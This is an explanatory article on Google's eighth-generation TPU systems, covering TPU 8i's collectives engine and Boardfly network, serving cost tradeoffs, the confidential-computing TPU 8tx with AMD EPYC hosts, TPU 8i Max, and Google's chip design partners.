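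Without a CAE, a partial sum arriving from another chip during an AllReduce crosses from the network hardware to a compute die, and may be stored in HBM on the way. The compute die adds its own numbers and sends the result back to the network hardware, which passes it on. The CAE does the addition beside the network hardware, so the data doesn't have to cross the package or go through HBM. Three months before the launch, Ma and Patterson had recommended a similar design, with the compute engine close to the network interface and small incoming packets stored in SRAM instead of DRAM.

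The SparseCores helped little with the small collectives of decoding, but on Ironwood they also sort tokens by expert, so removing them means another part of TPU 8i must do the sorting. Gupta and Mugazambi don't explain which part. The matrix unit is a good candidate for small batches. Ibarra and colleagues describe a method that rearranges the tokens with an ordinary matrix multiplication, and on Ironwood it raised throughput by 5% to 7% with 64 to 128 requests in progress.

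Google claims that the CAE reduces the on-chip latency of collectives by up to five times. That figure excludes the time data spends travelling between chips, which Google shortened separately with the Boardfly layout. If a collective took 10 microseconds, 6 of them on the chip, a fivefold cut would reduce the on-chip time to 1.2 microseconds and the total to 5.2, making the whole collective about twice as fast. Google hasn't published the actual split between on-chip time and time between chips.

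In the example, reducing each collective from 10 microseconds to 5 shortens every step by 0.9 milliseconds. This would increase tokens per second by 46% on a chip with one user, but by only 8% on a chip with 64 users. The CAE therefore mainly helps services that need fast answers.

### Axion host processors

The host receives requests, selects which ones to process together in the next step and starts the work on the TPUs. These tasks are small, but they recur at every step, and a step may last only two milliseconds. Vahdat wrote that Google doubled the number of host CPUs per server. Every two TPU 8i chips now share one Arm-based Axion CPU.

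Google also divides each server using NUMA (non-uniform memory access), in which each processor reaches its own memory faster than its neighbour's. Keeping a task on one processor and in that processor's memory avoids slower memory access and prevents other tasks from interfering.

An Ironwood test shows how much such housekeeping can slow inference, whichever processor does it. At every step, the software had been preparing scheduling data for the largest possible number of requests. Ibarra and colleagues report that preparing data only for the requests in progress cut the overhead from 283 to 97 microseconds and raised throughput by 8%. Google has given no figure for how much the new hosts add to TPU 8i's speed.

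### Speed per user and total throughput

Bigger batches raise total throughput but slow down each user's answer, as *SiFAR* (2026) explains. The speed that users expect limits how big a batch can get, a constraint that *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) examines. The same example model shows the terms of the trade:

| Users per chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per token, relative to the last row |
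|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 510 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 420 | 1,700 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 240 | 3,900 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 91 | 5,800 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 33 | 6,600 | 1.0 |

The chip costs the same per hour in every row, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chip produces in that hour. Raising each user's speed from 33 to 91 tokens per second adds only about a tenth to the cost of a token, but raising it from 240 to 510 makes each token more than seven times as expensive, because the chip reads the same parameters and waits for the same collectives while serving far fewer users.

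Measurements on Ironwood show the same pattern. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 in FP8 and found that at 20 tokens per second per user, one chip processed 9,364 tokens per second, counting both prompts and answers. Their cost estimates imply about $0.036 per million tokens at that speed and $0.181, about five times as much, at 100 tokens per second per user. At the cheaper setting, users also waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token.

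Adding chips is the other way to speed up an answer. Davies and colleagues calculate that a single user of Llama 3 405B gets 86 tokens per second from 8 chips and 776 from 128, which is about nine times the speed with sixteen times as many chips.

Speculative decoding reduces this tradeoff. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. It keeps the predictions that match what it would have produced and discards the rest, so the answer doesn't change. If it keeps three tokens on average, each reading of its parameters yields three tokens, and the user gets the answer almost three times as fast. The checking uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle, so TPU 8i can put some of its 10.1 petaFLOPS to use during decoding.

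### The claim of 80% better performance per dollar

Google's main claim for TPU 8i is that it delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood. An operator spending the same amount would get 1.8 times as many tokens, so each token would cost about 56% of what it costs on Ironwood. Vahdat described this as serving "nearly twice the customer volume at the same cost".

The conditions on the 80% figure vary between Google's texts. Vahdat gave none. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote "up to 80%", particularly for large mixture-of-experts models at low-latency targets. By mid-November, Google Cloud's product page gave the figure only for low-latency inference with such models. None of these texts specifies a model, a latency target, a number format or a price.

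The latency target matters most, as the example model shows. The table below compares TPU 8i using FP4 parameters with Ironwood using FP8, assuming that a collective takes 5 microseconds on TPU 8i and 10 on Ironwood.

| Tokens per second for each user | Users per Ironwood chip | Users per TPU 8i chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 143 | 221 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 57.3 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 16.5 | 34.0 | 2.1 |
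| 200 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 3.4 |

At 200 tokens per second, Ironwood has little time left after reading the parameters and waiting for other chips, so it can serve very few users and TPU 8i looks far better. At 30 tokens per second, memory capacity limits Ironwood, and TPU 8i's advantage is close to the ratio of the two chips' HBM capacities.

These ratios are per chip. If a TPU 8i cost 20% more to buy and run than an Ironwood chip, its advantage per dollar would be 1.3 times at 100 tokens per second and 2.9 times at 200. Google's figure of 1.8 falls between these, so it is plausible for a fairly demanding speed target, but it would be a poor guide for a customer who runs large batches overnight. With 8-bit parameters on both chips, the per-chip ratio at 200 tokens per second would fall from 3.4 to about 2.5.

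The extra SRAM probably contributes little to this claimed improvement, because Kushnir and colleagues found no lasting benefit from extra SRAM for models with many experts. The improvement more likely comes from native FP4, the larger HBM and the faster exchange between chips.

By mid-November, no outside test had confirmed or refuted the 80% gain in performance per dollar claimed for TPU 8i. Google Cloud still listed the chip as "coming soon" alongside TPU 8i Max, which has twice the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth. Ibarra and colleagues plan to run their benchmark on TPU 8i. If the full 80% gain applied to their Ironwood result at 100 tokens per second, the cost would fall from $0.181 to about $0.10 per million tokens.

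### Generating samples for reinforcement learning

Google also recommends TPU 8i for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a set of answers, learns from their scores and then writes the next set. Nobody is waiting to read these answers, so the operator can run many at once on each chip, accepting slower generation for a lower cost per token. TPU 8i's lead over Ironwood in the example is smallest under these conditions. But if the training step needs the whole set, it must wait for the longest answer. An answer of 50,000 tokens takes 25 minutes at 33 tokens per second and three and a half minutes at 240. As the shorter answers finish, fewer remain on each chip and each generation step gets quicker. Waiting for other chips then takes up a growing share of each generation step, so the CAE becomes more useful.

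The larger HBM makes it easier to train a model and generate answers with it on the same chips. Training a trillion-parameter model with the usual three 32-bit numbers per parameter takes 12 TB, and an FP4 copy for generating answers adds 0.5 TB. The 64 TPU 8i chips in the example have 18.4 TB in total, which leaves almost 6 TB for gradients, caches and other working data. The same number of Ironwood chips has 12.3 TB, which is enough for the training numbers but not for the FP4 copy as well.

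Scoring may need ordinary processors, for instance to run a program the model has written. Vahdat and Lohmeyer assign that work, and the coordination of agents, to separate CPU servers. Some training takes place inside world models, AI systems that simulate an environment, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the eighth-generation chips can train and serve such models. If an agent trained inside a world model running on TPUs, the TPUs would have to generate its surroundings as well as its actions.

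## The Boardfly network

The Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE) shortens only the on-chip part of a collective operation. To shorten the rest, Google changed the layout of the links between TPU 8i chips. In a 3D torus, a message to a distant chip passes through other chips on the way, and each link it crosses is one hop. The new layout, Boardfly, needs fewer hops between distant chips.

How much this helps depends on the traffic. When a dense model (one in which every token uses all the parameters) trains on a torus of any size, nearly every transfer goes to a neighbour one hop away. A mixture-of-experts model may send a token to any chip. Suppose each of 1,024 chips sends one token to eight experts, each equally likely to be on any chip. In a torus of that size, each chip has exactly one other chip farthest from it, so about eight of the 8,192 messages will take the longest route in the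 network, and the next layer can't start until they arrive.

### Boards, groups and the pod

Boardfly has three levels, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe from the bottom up:

- A board is a tray of four chips with direct links between them. It also has 16 external links, four per chip.
- A group is eight boards, or 32 chips. Copper cables connect every board to the other seven.
- A pod is 36 groups, or 1,152 chips. Optical links connect every group to the other 35, by way of optical circuit switches.

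A pod runs up to 1,024 chips at a time, or 32 groups. The other four groups, with 128 chips in total, are probably spares. Any 32 of the 36 groups work equally well because each group has a direct link to all the others.

Each board uses 11 of its 16 external links inside its group, which leaves five for the rest of the pod. A group of eight boards therefore has 40 optical links, five more than the 35 it needs to reach the other groups. Inside the group, each board needs only seven copper links to reach every other board. Since each has 11, some pairs of boards must have more than one link between them.

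### Counting the hops

In a ring, the farthest chip is halfway round. For a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 chips, the longest route is therefore

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

In Boardfly, a message between groups takes at most these steps:

1. Across its own board, to the chip with a copper link to the right board.
2. Over the copper link.
3. Across that board, to the chip with the optical link to the destination group.
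4. Over the optical link.
5. Across the board where it arrives, to the chip with the right copper link.
6. Over that copper link.
7. Across the last board to the destination chip.

That makes seven hops in total, with three in the first group, one between groups and three in the last. The network diameter falls from 16 to 7, a cut of 56%. Krause (2026), in *Shiftfly*, simulated a full pod of 1,152 chips and also found a diameter of seven. His model gives each board only seven copper links inside the group, but the links it leaves out could only shorten routes.

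The older inference pods, TPU v5e and v6e, arrange 256 chips in a flat 16 × 16 torus with a diameter of 8 + 8 = 16 hops, the same as Google's 1,024-chip torus. TPU 8i's pod has 4.5 times as many chips as those pods and less than half their diameter.

Google's descriptions differ on how the four chips on a board are connected. Gupta and Mugazambi's text describes a ring, but the captions in their diagram and Vahdat's launch post describe the chips as fully connected. Opposite chips in a ring of four are two hops apart, so the longest route, which crosses four boards, would take 11 hops instead of 7. Careful placement of the extra copper links might shorten that route, but full connection is the more likely reading because it directly gives Google's figure of seven hops.

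Full connection also means that each chip has seven links, three on the board and four leaving it, while a torus needs only six. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that TPU 8tx, announced in November, puts TPU 8t silicon on a Boardfly network. So either TPU 8t has a seventh link that its torus doesn't use, or TPU 8tx has different boards.

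### Average distance and small jobs

Most messages travel less than the diameter, which is the distance between the two chips that are farthest apart. The average distance around a ring is a quarter of its length, so the average in the 8 × 8 × 16 torus is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hops. In Boardfly, a message between groups takes about 2.3 hops on average to reach the right exit from its group, one to cross to the next group and another 2.3 to reach its destination. Including the few messages that stay inside a group, the average is about 5.5 hops. This is about a third less than in the torus, a much smaller reduction than in the diameter.

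The difference is larger for the slowest messages. Only one destination in 1,024 is at the torus's maximum distance of 16 hops, while almost a quarter are at Boardfly's maximum of seven. Boardfly's routes vary much less in length, which suits an exchange that can't finish until its last message arrives.

Boardfly's advantage also depends on how many chips a job uses. The table assumes one copper link between each pair of boards and one optical link between each pair of groups.

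| Chips | Torus | Longest route, torus | Longest route, Boardfly | Average, torus | Average, Boardfly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 512 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 16 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |

For a model that fits on 64 chips, a torus is slightly better than Boardfly on both measures. Google could change that by redirecting the unused optical links to the groups in the job. If all 40 links connected the job's two groups, every chip could have its own link to the other group, and no route would need more than four hops. Gupta and Mugazambi don't say whether the switches do this.

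### Bandwidth and cost

A short route helps little if many messages are queuing for the same link. In *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, Green, Yuki and Thottethodi (2026) name three limits that no schedule of messages can overcome: too little capacity between parts of the network, too few alternative routes, and too much load on particular links.

The usual measure of a network's capacity is the bandwidth between its two halves. If a chip divides its 2.4 TB per second evenly among its links, each link carries 400 GB per second in the torus and about 343 in Boardfly, counting both directions. Cutting the 8 × 8 × 16 torus in half across its long side breaks 64 rings in two places each, or 128 links, which together carry 51 TB per second. In Boardfly, each of the 16 groups in one half has one link to each of the 16 groups in the other, and these 256 links together carry 88 TB per second.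 So for traffic that spreads evenly over the whole pod, Boardfly should offer about 70% more bandwidth as well as shorter routes.

The torus is better for traffic between neighbours. A torus chip can use its full 2.4 TB per second to exchange data with adjacent chips. In Boardfly, 32 chips share the 40 optical links that leave their group, or about 430 GB per second per chip. ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that the torus suits training better and that TPU 8i supports several layouts, including Boardfly.

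Boardfly also uses fairly few optical links, which cost more than copper over short distances. A group has 40 for 32 chips, or 1.25 per chip, compared with 96 for a 64-chip cube in a torus, or 1.5 per chip. Boardfly needs fewer because it uses copper cables inside each group, which xpu.pub equates with a rack.

Google compares Boardfly with a plain torus, which isn't the best layout its optical switches could produce. According to SemiAnalysis, a twisted torus, in which the wraparound links are offset, has a slightly shorter average route. Green and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose the links between the 64-chip cubes of Google's training systems. In their simulations, the resulting networks completed all-to-all exchanges 1.6 times as fast on average as the best torus variants. Boardfly would have a smaller lead over such a network than over the plain torus.

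### Why the latency gain is "up to" 50%

Google claims that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for communication-intensive workloads. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reported that Google had recorded this improvement, but Gupta and Mugazambi don't name the workload, the message size or the number of chips.

The time a message takes has three parts:

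latency = fixed overhead + hops × delay per hop + message size / bandwidth

Boardfly reduces only the number of hops. The fixed overhead includes preparing the message and processing it on arrival. Suppose this takes 2 microseconds and each hop takes 1 microsecond:

| Message | Torus, microseconds | Boardfly, microseconds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, longest route | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Small, average route | 10 | 7.5 | 25% |
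| Takes 30 microseconds to transmit, longest route | 48 | 39 | 19% |

With quite a small overhead, a 56% cut in hops therefore becomes a 50% cut in latency, but only on the longest route and with small messages. A mixture-of-experts exchange during decoding meets these conditions because each chip sends a few tokens to many others and waits for the last reply. Latency falls much less for large messages.

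Hops also differ in length. Light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre, so a long optical link can take much longer to cross than a short copper one. If Google built the 1,024-chip torus from its usual cubes, the longest route would cross four optical links, one in each of the two short dimensions and two in the long one. Boardfly's longest route crosses only one, so its real advantage could be larger than the difference in hop count.

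Like the CAE, Boardfly helps most when each chip serves few users. With many users per chip, even halving the wait would shorten a decoding step by only a few percent.

### Dragonfly and uneven traffic

Gupta and Mugazambi say the Dragonfly topology inspired Boardfly. Kim, Dally and colleagues proposed Dragonfly for supercomputers in 2008, in *Technology-Driven, Highly-Scalable Dragonfly Topology*; one of the four authors worked at Google. Long cables between cabinets dominated the cost of such networks, so they designed Dragonfly to minimize the number of long cables each message crosses. It connects the routers in a group so closely that the group acts as a single router with a very large number of ports. Each group can then link directly to every other, so a message between groups crosses only one long cable.

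Routers in a standard Dragonfly network have dozens of ports, enough for each one to link directly to all the others in its group. A TPU has to forward messages itself and has only about seven links, so it can't connect directly to the other 31 chips in its group. Google therefore added the board as an extra level, which is why Boardfly needs up to three hops inside a group where a standard Dragonfly needs one.

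Kim and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the links. A message usually crosses one local link at each end of its route and one long link between them, so the local links need about twice the capacity of the long ones. Each Boardfly board has 11 copper and five optical links, close to that ratio, which probably explains why Google used more than seven copper links.

A Dragonfly network can slow down when all the chips in one group send to the same other group, because they may have to share a single direct link. Kim and colleagues simulated this case on a network of about 1,000 endpoints with 32 in each group, almost the same shape as a Boardfly pod. When every message took the shortest route, throughput was limited to 1/32 of capacity. In Boardfly, 32 chips sharing one optical link would each get about 5 GB per second of one-way bandwidth, compared with about 170 GB per second when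 traffic is spread evenly.

Inference can produce this pattern, for example when one group processes prompts and passes the KV caches to another group for decoding. A 42 GB cache would take about a quarter of a second to cross a single optical link. If the sending group could spread the data over its links to all 35 other groups, and those groups passed it on, the transfer would take less than 10 milliseconds on an otherwise idle network.

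The standard remedy is to send messages through another group. Valiant routing picks that group at random for each message. This balances the load, but each message crosses two long links instead of one, so throughput can't exceed about half of capacity. In the simulation, throughput came close to that limit under the worst traffic. On Boardfly, the detour would raise the longest route to 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 hops, still fewer than the torus needs.

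With evenly spread traffic, the detours would waste half the network's capacity. Adaptive routing therefore sends each message by the direct route or a detour, depending on queue lengths. In a Dragonfly, the router making the choice often has no direct connection to the crowded long link and detects the crowding only after the queues in between have filled. Kim and colleagues sped up detection by measuring how long the next router took to confirm that it had free space. With large buffers, this cut delays at moderate loads by a factor of more than 20.

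Google hasn't described how TPU 8i routes messages, so it is unclear whether Boardfly has any of these remedies. According to Green and colleagues, the networks of TPU v4 to TPU 8t use fixed tables to set the routes for each job. Each link has two virtual channels, which are separate queues that prevent messages from blocking each other in a circle. Kim and colleagues' scheme needs two virtual channels for direct routes and three for detours. If Google kept the older arrangement for TPU 8i, it would have to prevent crowding mainly through software, by putting chips that exchange a lot of data in the same group and spreading popular experts over many groups.

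Krause simulated groups of AI agents that request the same stored data. On Boardfly, placing the agents near each other reduced the network traffic for each request by 21.5%. With equally good placement, switching to his proposed layout saved only another 2.9%.

### Larger networks and switched networks

Boardfly can't grow much beyond its present size without longer routes. Each group has 40 optical links, so it can connect directly to 40 others, which allows at most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. In a larger network, some routes must pass through intermediate groups, and each additional crossing adds four hops. Krause puts the diameter at 15 hops for four connected pods and 23 for 400,000 chips.

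Krause's alternative, Shiftfly, keeps Google's boards and groups but connects each group to only some of the others, in a regular pattern that keeps every group within a few steps. It needs 11 hops for one pod, four more than Boardfly, but still needs 11 for four pods, and 19 for 400,000 chips. He concludes that Boardfly is the right choice for one pod. In theory, a network of 1,152 chips with seven links each could have a diameter as low as four hops, but it may be impossible to build one, and the theoretical limit ignores cable length and faults.

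In Nvidia's racks, the GPUs connect to switch chips instead of to each other, so messages don't pass through other GPUs on the way to their destination. According to the circuit-board supplier NextPCB, any GPU can communicate with any other at full bandwidth. In a torus or Boardfly, chips use part of their link bandwidth to forward messages for others. The average route is 5.5 hops, and a message occupies a link for each hop, which is why a TPU 8i chip can send only about 170 GB per second in an evenly spread exchange, although its links can send 1,200 GB per second in total.

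Nvidia's switched design needs switch chips and the power to run them, and the number of ports on a switch limits how many GPUs one layer can connect. Boardfly's optical switches only redirect light, so the TPUs have to route individual messages themselves, but Google can connect 1,152 chips without any packet switches between them. At the same link speed, a model that fits on the GPUs connected by one set of switches should therefore get better all-to-all bandwidth from Nvidia's design, while a model that needs more chips may do better on Boardfly.

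## The two systems added in November 2026: TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max

On November 9, 2026, Google added two systems to its eighth generation of TPUs. TPU 8tx is mainly for confidential inference, and TPU 8i Max is for work with very long texts. Google built them from the two chips it had announced in April, although Dotson (2026) called TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max new chips in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*. TPU 8tx combines TPU 8t silicon with a different host processor and the Boardfly network. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package.

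Google added both systems in response to customer requests, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). Regulated organisations wanted encryption that protects sensitive data during computation. Other customers needed more memory bandwidth for larger context windows, which let a model consider more text at once.

Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* compares the four systems:

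| | Silicon | Host processor | Network | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | TPU 8t | Axion | 3D torus | Large-scale pre-training |
| TPU 8i | TPU 8i | Axion | Boardfly | Serving, sampling and reasoning |
| TPU 8tx | TPU 8t | AMD EPYC, 5th generation | Boardfly | Confidential inference, small-scale training |
| TPU 8i Max | Two TPU 8i chips | Not stated | Not stated | Long-context agents |

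### TPU 8tx

Google Cloud aims TPU 8tx at governments and regulated companies that want to run AI models and agents alongside their most sensitive data. They could also fine-tune a model on that data, or distil the model by training a smaller one to imitate it. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that customers could do all this without moving the data between clusters.

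Each TPU 8tx chip uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, so it should have the same arithmetic speed and memory, and it lacks TPU 8i's Collectives Acceleration Engine. This makes TPU 8tx slower than TPU 8i at decoding. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on 64 chips, with 64 users per chip, TPU 8tx needs about 13.2 milliseconds to read the parameters and caches, compared with 10 for TPU 8i. If each collective takes 7.5 microseconds on TPU 8tx, instead of 5 on TPU 8i, each user gets about 69 tokens per second, compared with 91 on TPU 8i.

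Google claims that TPU 8tx has as little as half the latency of TPU 8t. EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no test conditions. Google claimed the same gain for the Boardfly network in April, so the network probably accounts for most or all of it. If so, small installations would benefit much less. Boardfly cuts the longest route between chips from 16 hops to seven in a 1,024-chip system, but the longest route in a 64-chip torus is already only six hops.

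### How confidential computing works

Cloud providers normally encrypt data in storage and as it travels over a network. But a processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, so a readable copy sits in memory. Several customers often share a cloud server. Each has a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, and a program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines. Someone who controls the hypervisor could copy a customer's prompts or a developer's model weights (the model's parameters) from memory.

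AMD's answer is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a separate key, according to AMD. It also isolates that memory from the hypervisor, as AIwire's *AMD Expands Confidential Computing Presence on Google Cloud* (2022) explains. TechRadar notes that Google has yet to publish key security details of TPU 8tx, but AMD's account and the usual design of confidential systems suggest this sequence:

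1. The server starts a protected virtual machine. A security processor inside the EPYC chip creates a key for it and withholds that key from the hypervisor. The CPU encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the processor.
2. The CPU produces an attestation report, a signed statement that identifies the processor, its firmware and the software that started. The customer checks the signature and compares the contents with what they should be.
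3. The system checks the identity and security settings of each TPU. Only a TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. The customer releases the keys to the model and the private data.
5. The data travels to the TPU in encrypted form. The TPU decrypts it and computes while hardware barriers keep other software out.
6. The answers return to the host in encrypted form.

For the third step, AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) describes extending the protected area to devices that support TDISP, an industry standard for connecting hardware to protected virtual machines. Existing programs can run inside these virtual machines without code changes.

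The design keeps out the hypervisor, other customers on the same server and the cloud provider's administrators. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). The design should also make it harder for data-centre staff to reach the data. This matters more now that Google lets some customers install TPUs in their own data centres, an option that will include TPU 8tx for selected customers, according to TechRadar. With this protection, a developer could run its model on another company's premises with less risk that the company copies the weights.

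Attestation proves only that the hardware is genuine, that it started the expected software and that the protection is on. The protection needs checking because the cloud provider or server manufacturer has to enable AMD's security features, according to EconoTimes. Attestation doesn't prove that the software is free of bugs, and encrypted memory won't stop an agent inside the protected machine from sending a secret document to the wrong person. Customers also have to trust the companies that designed the hardware. With TPU 8tx, they need to trust Google less as the cloud operator, but they still depend on it as the designer of the TPU.

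AMD claims that encryption protects data in host memory and in transit between the CPU and the TPU, and that hardware isolation protects it while the TPU is running. Isolation blocks unauthorised reading but doesn't necessarily encrypt the contents of the HBM. A large model also sends partial results between TPUs, so those links need protection too.

Google claims a near-zero performance penalty. This is plausible for the connection to the host, because little data crosses it during inference. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB of text. Any slowdown from encryption would matter more if KV caches overflowed into host memory. The connection, PCIe Gen5 with 16 lanes, carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, a hundredth of the speed at which the chip reads its HBM. Even without encryption, one user's 1.2 GB cache from the example would take about 19 milliseconds to cross it.

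### Why Google used AMD's processor

The host CPU creates the protected virtual machine and decides which devices may read its memory, so the security of the whole system depends on it. Google hasn't directly explained why it didn't use Axion. TechRadar found a likely reason in Google's documentation, which lists only AMD and Intel machines as supporting confidential virtual machines. In mid-November, the same documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

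Google has used AMD's SEV for confidential virtual machines since 2020, and its security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor. With Axion, Google would have had to qualify a new chain of trust before selling a product sold mainly on security. This explains why Google chose AMD over Axion better than it explains why Google chose AMD over Intel, whose processors it also supports. The change also brings back x86 hosts, which xpu.pub says Google used before Axion, and this helps customers with existing x86 software.

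The EPYC model, codenamed Turin, dates from October 2024. According to ServeTheHome, which TechRadar cites, Google chose it because both it and the TPU 8t use PCIe Gen5. AMD's newer Venice processor supports Gen6, but the TPU couldn't use the extra speed. ServeTheHome also linked the choice to Google's qualification schedule for 2027, so wide availability before then looks unlikely.

### TPU 8i Max

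Google Cloud says TPU 8i Max has double the compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. It gives no absolute figures, so the package figures below are derived from TPU 8i's specifications. Tom's Hardware arrived at the same figures for compute, SRAM and bandwidth.

| | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max package (derived) | Each chip in the package (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak petaFLOPS in FP4 | 10.1 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
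| SRAM | 384 MB | 768 MB | 384 MB |
| HBM bandwidth | 8.6 TB/s | 17.2 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 576 GB, if both chips keep all their memory | 288 GB |
| Peak operations per byte of HBM traffic | 1,174 | 1,174 | 1,174 |

The HBM capacity is the least certain figure. Dotson wrote that Google had doubled the memory, but Google Cloud mentions only its bandwidth. The bandwidth suggests more memory, because 17.2 TB per second requires at least 14 stacks even at HBM3E's maximum speed of 1,254 GB per second per stack. Two unmodified TPU 8i chips would have 16 stacks.

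In the earlier example, a token needs about 123 KB of cache, so a conversation of a million tokens needs about 123 GB. One TPU 8i takes about 14 milliseconds to read that much, and a TPU 8i Max package takes about 7 if its two chips share the work. The package's 768 MB of SRAM matters much less because it holds the cache for only about 6,200 tokens, or 0.6% of the conversation.

Two separate TPU 8i chips could also divide the cache and read it in 7 milliseconds. The package's advantage is that its chips sit closer together and may exchange partial results faster, but Google hasn't given the speed of the connection between them. It also hasn't said whether the package appears to software as one large device or two. If it appears as two, a programmer still has to split the model and cache between them.

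The network could become a tighter limit, because Google Cloud's list of doubled features doesn't include ICI bandwidth. If a package has the same 2.4 TB per second as a single TPU 8i, each chip gets half as much as before. A mixture-of-experts model, which exchanges data in every layer, might then gain much less than a factor of two per package.

The clearest gain is in floor space, because Google says it can fit twice as much silicon in the existing rack footprint. Google Cloud also promises more computing power per watt, but doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the power they need. If a TPU 8i draws about 1.05 kilowatts, as Google's April efficiency claims imply, 32 of them would draw 34 kilowatts and 32 Max packages, with two chips each, would draw 67. Any efficiency gain would have to come from shorter connections or from parts that the two chips share. A data centre short of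 space would therefore benefit more than one short of electricity.

### Missing specifications, prices and dates

Three days after the announcement, Tom's Hardware wrote that Google had not shared specifications, prices or ship dates for either system. It listed the host processor, network and HBM capacity of TPU 8i Max as unstated. Google Cloud's product page marked both systems as "coming soon".

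Price matters especially for TPU 8i Max, because if a package costs twice as much as a TPU 8i and does twice the work, the cost per token stays the same. For TPU 8tx, buyers also need to know how much the protection adds to the price and which parts of the system it covers.

### A training chip in an inference product

In April, Vahdat introduced TPU 8t and TPU 8i as "two distinct, purpose-built architectures for training and inference", but said that both chips could do both jobs. Less than seven months later, Google offered the training chip in a system mainly for inference, which shows how much the host and network contribute to a TPU system's purpose. Boardfly, which Google introduced with its inference chip, also works with the training chip.

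The chip itself still affects performance. In the example above, TPU 8tx decodes about a quarter more slowly than TPU 8i, mostly because it has lower memory bandwidth, which changing the host or network cannot fix. "Training" and "inference" therefore describe the complete systems better than they describe what each chip can do, although the chips differ in which job they do more cheaply.

TPU 8tx is also evidence for Google's modular approach, which the company says can produce specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". Designing a new TPU normally takes two to three years, so reusing an existing one saves a lot of work. But the time between the two announcements is a poor measure of development time, because Google may have started on TPU 8tx long before April and hadn't released it by mid-November. AMD says the protection relies partly on security features in the TPU.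 Since the silicon is unchanged, TPU 8t probably had those features from the start, and Google would have had to plan them years earlier.

Google's choice of TPU 8t silicon makes sense for customers who want to train and run models on the same private data. TPU 8i would serve their users faster, but TPU 8t has about 25% more peak arithmetic speed for training. A bank with one protected cluster may well accept slower decoding if it can also fine-tune its models there.

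## Google's chip partners and the Marvell deal

Google doesn't manufacture its TPUs, and it shares the design work with companies that specialise in turning a customer's plans into working chips. In early 2026 its TPU design partners were Broadcom and MediaTek. In July it signed a broad agreement with another such company, Marvell Technology, which then gave Google the right to buy almost 59 million of its shares.

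### From Google's design to a finished chip

A custom chip passes through several companies:

1. **Architecture.** Google decides what the chip contains, such as the size of the matrix unit and the amount of SRAM, and writes out its logic in a hardware description language.
2. **Physical design.** A partner turns that description into a layout, with a position for each of the billions of transistors and a route for each wire. Signals have to arrive on time, and no part of the chip may overheat.
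3. **Manufacture.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, builds the layout on silicon wafers, layer by layer, and the wafers are then cut into dies. This takes months, and a serious mistake in the layout means starting again.
4. **Packaging.** The dies and the HBM stacks go side by side on a base with very fine wiring. The HBM comes from one of three memory makers: SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

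The partner also supplies blocks it has already designed and tested. The most important are the SerDes circuits, which send data off the chip at very high speed and recover it at the other end of a cable. A TPU 8 chip can send 9,600 gigabits per second over its ICI links. At 200 gigabits per second per lane, that takes 48 SerDes lanes, and each has to recover data from a signal that the cable has distorted. Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* describes such parts as plumbing that takes years to qualify. Even a customer that can design an excellent matrix unit may therefore have good reason to buy its SerDes from someone else.

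Often the partner also orders the wafers and sells the finished chips to the customer, so its profit margin applies to TSMC's work as well as its own. The customer can instead buy more of the parts directly and pay the partner only for the partner's own work. For a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand, this choice can matter as much as the partner's design fee.

### Broadcom and MediaTek

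According to press reports, Broadcom was Google's partner on TPU 8t (Sunfish) and MediaTek was its partner on TPU 8i (Zebrafish). Broadcom is an American maker of network and custom chips. MediaTek is a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors. Reports differ on whether the chips use TSMC's 3-nanometre process or its newer 2-nanometre process, which packs transistors more densely but costs more per wafer.

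Futurum describes MediaTek's role as supplying cost-optimised TPUs, which is an odd description of TPU 8i, the larger of the two chips. If MediaTek does save Google money, the saving probably comes from MediaTek's lower prices rather than a smaller chip. TPU 8i's separate I/O die would make the work easier to share, because a partner could design that die while Google kept more control of the two compute dies.

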